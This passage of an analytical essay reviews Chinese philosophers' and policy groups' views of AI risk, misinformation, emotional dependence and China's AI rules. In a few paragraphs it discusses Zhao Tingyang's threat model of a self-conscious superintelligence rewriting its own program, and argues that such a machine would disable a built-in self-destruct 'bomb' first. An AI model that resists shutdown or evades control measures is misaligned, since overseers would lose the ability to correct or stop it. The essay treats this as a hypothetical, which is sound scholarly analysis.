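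Zhao Tingyang has written about the danger much more directly, and began before ChatGPT. In *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, Jeffrey Ding introduced English readers to an essay in which Zhao separates near dangers from a distant one. The near dangers are unemployment, the alienation of people from one another, AI weapons, and a paradox about self-driving cars. The distant one is superintelligence, which Zhao regards as an existential risk, according to Ding.

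Zhao's 2022 book develops the argument about superintelligence. In a review of *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Xuejian Zhou explains that Zhao treats current AI as a Turing machine, a device that follows given rules step by step. It has no self, so it can't deal with questions about itself or about the infinite. A "super Turing machine" with subjectivity and free will could rewrite its own program and society's norms to suit its own interests. This would put humanity's existence at risk, a problem Zhao calls "de-existence".

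Zhao thinks a machine might become self-conscious through language. People can use a natural language to discuss anything, including the language itself and the rules they live by. If AI invented a universal language with the same power, it could use that language to reinterpret and rebuild every program, including its own. Zhao therefore sees the danger in a machine's potential for self-consciousness, not in what AI can do now.

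This threshold for danger is probably too high. The genetic algorithms in Boden's example already change their own rules, and nobody thinks they are aware of anything. A system with no interests of its own could also do great damage while pursuing a goal someone gave it. Zhao's worry about AI weapons covers part of this risk, but the book's main argument could lead readers to relax as long as machines show no sign of a self.

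Zhao's safety conditions are more concrete than anything in Duan's texts. Ding lists three:

- Energy must be practically unlimited, for example from very efficient solar power, so that people and superintelligence don't compete for it.
- Engineers must build in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming.
- The world needs a new political order, which Zhao calls Tianxia (天下, "all under heaven").

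Plentiful energy would remove one cause of conflict, but people and machines could still compete for land or minerals. The problem with the bomb is harder to solve, because a machine clever enough to redesign itself would have good reason to disable the bomb first. The machine might also not need to change its program, since a language model running the same code can behave very differently when given new instructions or its own earlier notes.

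Tianxia is a system meant to include everyone and to secure peace and the shared interests of people from different cultures. Xuejian Zhou reports Zhao's view that only such a system can manage the world's technological risks, and Zhou sees its main application as restricting high-risk behaviour through global authority. Zhao has identified a real difficulty, since strict rules in one country don't help much if another builds the dangerous machine. But governments would have to hand power to an authority that does not exist, and if they expect AI to give them better weapons, they have a strong motive to refuse.

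### Where Duan and Zhao differ

Duan and Zhao both see a turning point when a machine begins to change its own rules. Duan and Yu, who judge AI more by what it does than by whether it resembles a mind, call this a metacognitive ability, while Zhao ties it to self-consciousness. They differ more over what should happen next. Duan and Yu would let AI create on its own after the screening, but Zhao would have it destroy itself if it tried to rewrite its program.

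They also rely on different kinds of protection. Duan and Yu rely heavily on alignment, and say its purpose is to calibrate AI's creations against the real world. Alignment usually means making AI fit human intentions and values. Their definition is narrower, because a system can describe the world accurately and still do terrible things in it. None of the conditions Ding lists depends on teaching a machine human values. Zhao wants to limit what a machine can do and give it fewer reasons to fight.

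Zhao's answer to the question of danger is better because it still applies if the machine turns against people. Duan's advice is far easier to follow, and a school could start on it next term, but it works only if someone else has already solved the problem Zhao is worried about.

### Probabilities, dates and pauses

No member of the Institute of Philosophy is known to have given a probability of human extinction from AI, predicted when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, or called for a pause in AI development, though one may have done so in a lecture or interview in Chinese. The nearest thing to a warning is Zhao's remark in the 2026 *Guangming Daily* interview that the wolf has really come. Zhao's idea of restricting high-risk behaviour through a global authority could include a pause, but that is an inference.

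The English edition of the Fudan report describes the risk of superintelligence as "existential" in nature, which could mislead English readers because the word here means "ontological". The release notice from CGAIG, the Fudan centre behind the report, uses the word in the same sense (*"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released*, 2026). Duan's listing as an adviser is therefore not evidence that Duan expects extinction. Yang and colleagues also mention the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, but only as one example of public concern. The letter had more than 30,000 signatures by February 2026.

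Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher, did sign that letter, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants a halt to work on superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding such signals. Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk and told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. But MIRI lists him as director of an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not at CASS.

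## Joint reports and press commentary on misinformation and social risks

Duan and Yi Zeng contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2023. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing and best known for its yearly meeting in the town of Wuzhen. It set up a working group on AI to collect views from companies, universities and standards bodies and to reach a consensus. The listed contributors come from 44 organisations. Seven people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, edited the text.

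The list of names doesn't show who wrote or argued for any passage, and the text offers few clues. Zeng had already signed the statement on extinction, yet the chapter on risks does not mention extinction. If even Zeng's best-known opinion is missing from the chapter, readers have no good way to identify Duan's.

A signed paper is better evidence of Duan's own view. In *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, Duan (2025) writes that the ethical risks of AI and the life sciences are causing serious international concern, while China's ethical governance of science is making institutional progress. Duan mildly approves of the state's direction here, but is discussing frontier science in general rather than chatbots.

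### The risks in the 2023 report

The working group notes that Samsung employees leaked confidential data, including measurements of semiconductor equipment, three times within 20 days of starting to use ChatGPT. It also cites a Microsoft study that found GPT-4 exaggerated the gender bias in its training data when it described people in various occupations. The group fears "model collapse", in which models get worse because developers train them on other models' output. It treats AI authorship as an open question, but warns that using articles or code without permission could infringe their owners' rights.

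In the chapter on risks, "loss of control" has a narrow meaning. A company that builds another company's model into its own software may not understand the whole system, so it may make more errors and lose control of the product.

The group cites an International Labour Organization estimate that generative AI could enhance 427 million jobs, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that it could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. The group is less clear about whose jobs are at risk. It says in one chapter that the internet, technology and finance industries are affected first, but in the English edition of the next chapter it says that physically intensive work may suffer most. The first claim is more plausible for systems that mainly produced text and pictures.

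The Chinese edition, 世界互联网大会 (2023), is the better source for exact wording and is sometimes blunter. It says AI "may replace" (可能会取代) those 300 million jobs. Where the English edition says people may fall under the "sway" of machines, the Chinese says they may become objects that machines dominate (机器支配的对象). The English edition also has at least one factual error, giving the early model GPT-1 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead of 117 million.

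### Ten points of consensus

The report's main text ends with ten recommendations. The opening one asks for a balance between development and safety, and the next three promote the industry through shared computing power and data, open-source models, training and international cooperation. The other six concern governance:

- Keep systems reliable and under timely human supervision.
- Disclose what they can and cannot do, and make them easier to explain.
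- Ask people's consent before training on their personal data.
- Use diverse training data and make access cheaper.
- Settle who is liable for damage, and make outputs traceable.
- Research value alignment, and make people better able to understand and supervise models.

The list's main weakness is that hardly anybody could object to it. The group sets no limit on error rates. It also doesn't settle who pays when a product built on another company's model does damage, though it had identified that risk. It counts watermarking as a method of value alignment, but a hidden mark in a picture doesn't change which images a model will produce. Yang and colleagues point to a more general problem in the 2026 Fudan report: ethical principles lack the binding force of law.

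The appendix is a long series of product examples, many from the contributors' own companies. According to IBM's entry, the company's software saved Citibank 30,000 hours of audit work. A group with fewer vendors might have held these examples to a higher standard.

### How a false statement reaches readers

Like Xu Yingjin, the working group traces hallucinations to imitation, and it adds that models don't understand what they imitate. Zhao Tingyang gives a fuller version of this idea in the 2026 *Guangming Daily* interview. The reporter, Chen Xue, brings up Zhao's image of a machine that has the coded message but not the codebook. Zhao answers that AI uses correlations to work out how the symbols relate to one another, but doesn't know the world they describe. Zhao also thinks AI speaks more correctly than at least 95% of people, but gives no basis for that number. Even when AI writes good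 Chinese, what it says about the world can be false.

The group's main evidence is a test by NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources. NewsGuard gave ChatGPT 100 prompts drawn from its database of false stories, and ChatGPT produced false or misleading claims for 80 of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test measured how readily ChatGPT went along with a falsehood, not how often it invented one when someone asked an honest question. The group also doesn't mention that OpenAI's newer model produced misinformation more often than its predecessor, although this finding is in the title of the NewsGuard article it cites.

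In the interview, Zhao credits AI's success partly to Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability as evidence arrives, and argues that a machine with unlimited data can correct itself so often that it comes close to necessary truth. But this depends on where the data come from. Suppose a system gives a rumour a probability of one half, and treats each web page that repeats it as twice as likely to appear if the rumour is true than if it is false. Five independent pages raise the odds from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of about 97%. If a single chatbot wrote all five, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the probability should be only about 67%. Language models don't keep such a tally for each claim, but repetition in their training data can cause similar errors, so the working group was right to worry about AI-generated text polluting that data.

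False statements can also reach people through the search results they use to check things. *New sources of inaccuracy?* gives an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, a summary in the search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Fake pictures and voices spread easily too. According to Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, generative AI has made convincing imitations faster and cheaper to create and vastly easier to scale. This fits Duan and Yu's remark that convincing inventions make truth harder to judge.

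The working group recommends better control over what models generate, watermarks, traceable output, and making sure people know when they are dealing with AI. These measures could help against a faked video of a politician if the watermark survives. They would have done little about the AI summary on bees, because it already appeared under an AI name and its source was ordinary satire, which a search for watermarks would not have flagged. A label shows where a statement came from but not whether it is true, and the label is lost when someone repeats a false answer in their own words.

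Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University also wants labelling and tracing. Liang was interviewed for Wang Meihua's *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* (2026), an article on AI ethics and governance in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*. Liang argues that in the long run people must learn to question what they see, and that schools should teach this early. This is close to Duan and Yu's case for judgement. Good judgement may lead viewers to ask who posted a video, but it can't help them spot a deepfake that has no visible flaw.

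### Emotional dependence and work

The confirmed press statements by institute members on these subjects come from Zhou Guoping and Zhao, both in 2026. Duan may also have given such interviews.

Zhou Mo's report quotes Zhou Guoping as saying in his Shenzhen speech that AI "has no real life, consciousness, emotions or moral sense" and can only simulate human feelings. It paraphrases his advice to use AI as a helper while holding on to empathy and moral judgement.

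People can grow attached to AI even if it has no feelings. The 2023 working group feared that frequent conversations with machines would make people emotionally dependent and draw them away from one another, and it mentioned cases in which a chatbot may have encouraged suicide. Wei Kai of CAICT, another contributor to the 2023 report, told Wang Meihua in 2026 that companion chatbots make people too dependent through human-like empathy and disrupt ordinary relationships. Wei's worries about dependence and false content closely match those in the 2023 text, which is another reason not to attribute its passages on these subjects to Duan.

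In Zhao's interview, Chen asks about a warning in Zhao's book that people who no longer need to labour may "lose happiness in happiness" (在幸福中失去幸福). Zhao answers that no entertainment stays interesting for long, cites Marx's view that labour is the human essence, and adds that labour seems to be the one thing people can do for ever without getting bored. Neither of them mentions income. For someone who has just been laid off, lost wages matter sooner than boredom, and the working group's concern about inequality is more relevant. Zhao's argument also doesn't show that the labour has to be a job, since raising children is labour too.

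Zhao also warns that technology begins as people's tool, then becomes a system that governs its users, and may eventually turn them into suppliers of its resources. This has already partly happened to anyone whose writing was used to train a model. The warning goes beyond the usual complaint about privacy, because a consent form can protect people's data without making them less dependent on the system.

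Zhao tentatively suggests that people should build only specialised AI, for tasks such as mathematics or engineering, and give up on AGI, although Zhao thinks AI will probably not wipe humanity out. The working group was much more optimistic about AGI, and the Chinese edition of its report presents generative AI as the "first light" (曙光) of AGI. Zhao's policy would do little about misinformation, since voice-cloning programs are already highly specialised.

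### What Chinese rules now require

Three sets of rules address many of these risks. The interim measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, the labelling rules (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法) on 1 September 2025, and the interim measures on human-like interactive services (人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法) in July 2026.

| Subject | Working group's proposal, November 2023 | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
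| False content | Make output more accurate, watermark it and keep it traceable | Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires effective steps to improve accuracy; the 2025 rules require labels |
| Privacy | Ask consent before training on personal data | Article 7 of the 2023 measures requires consent or another legal basis |
| Bias | Use diverse training data | Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires effective steps to prevent discrimination |
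| Copyright | Review whether existing law is adequate | Article 7 of the 2023 measures forbids training that infringes intellectual property |
| Emotional dependence | Reduce users' excessive dependence | Article 10 of the 2023 measures requires steps against over-reliance by minors; the 2026 measures cover human-like services |
| Work | Create jobs and train people | No specific duty in these three sets of rules |

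The 2023 measures legally require several things the working group wanted, but only for services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that uses a model only for its own research.

The resemblance is not evidence that the report influenced the rules. The 2023 measures took effect almost three months before the report came out. The group mentions them in its survey of Chinese policy, along with China's earlier provisions on "deep synthesis", which already required labels on some AI-made content. No known source shows that Duan or any other member of the institute shaped any of the three sets of rules.

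The labelling rules are far more precise than anything in the 2023 report. A provider must add a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn their users. A user may ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's duties and keep a record for at least six months. The rules forbid malicious removal of labels, but a screenshot usually loses the metadata. Someone who runs an open model on a home computer can also skip the labels.

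Tong Shijun, a philosopher at East China Normal University, summarises an article by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in *人工智能时代，是人类尊严的挑战时刻，也是彰显时刻* (2026), an essay on AI and human dignity, and calls the 2026 measures a ban on AI companion products for minors. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 was broader. It would have required companies to remind any user to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation when a user announced a plan for suicide. Even as a draft, it went much further than the working group's general request to reduce dependence. The two-hour threshold is crude, though, since a lonely person could become dependent on a chatbot by using it for 20 minutes a day.

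Tong, again following Schmidt, mentions an April 2026 court ruling that a company may not dismiss staff on the ground that AI has replaced them. This is the closest thing to a rule on employment in these sources. It protects people who already have a job, but not those whom a company never hires because software does the work.
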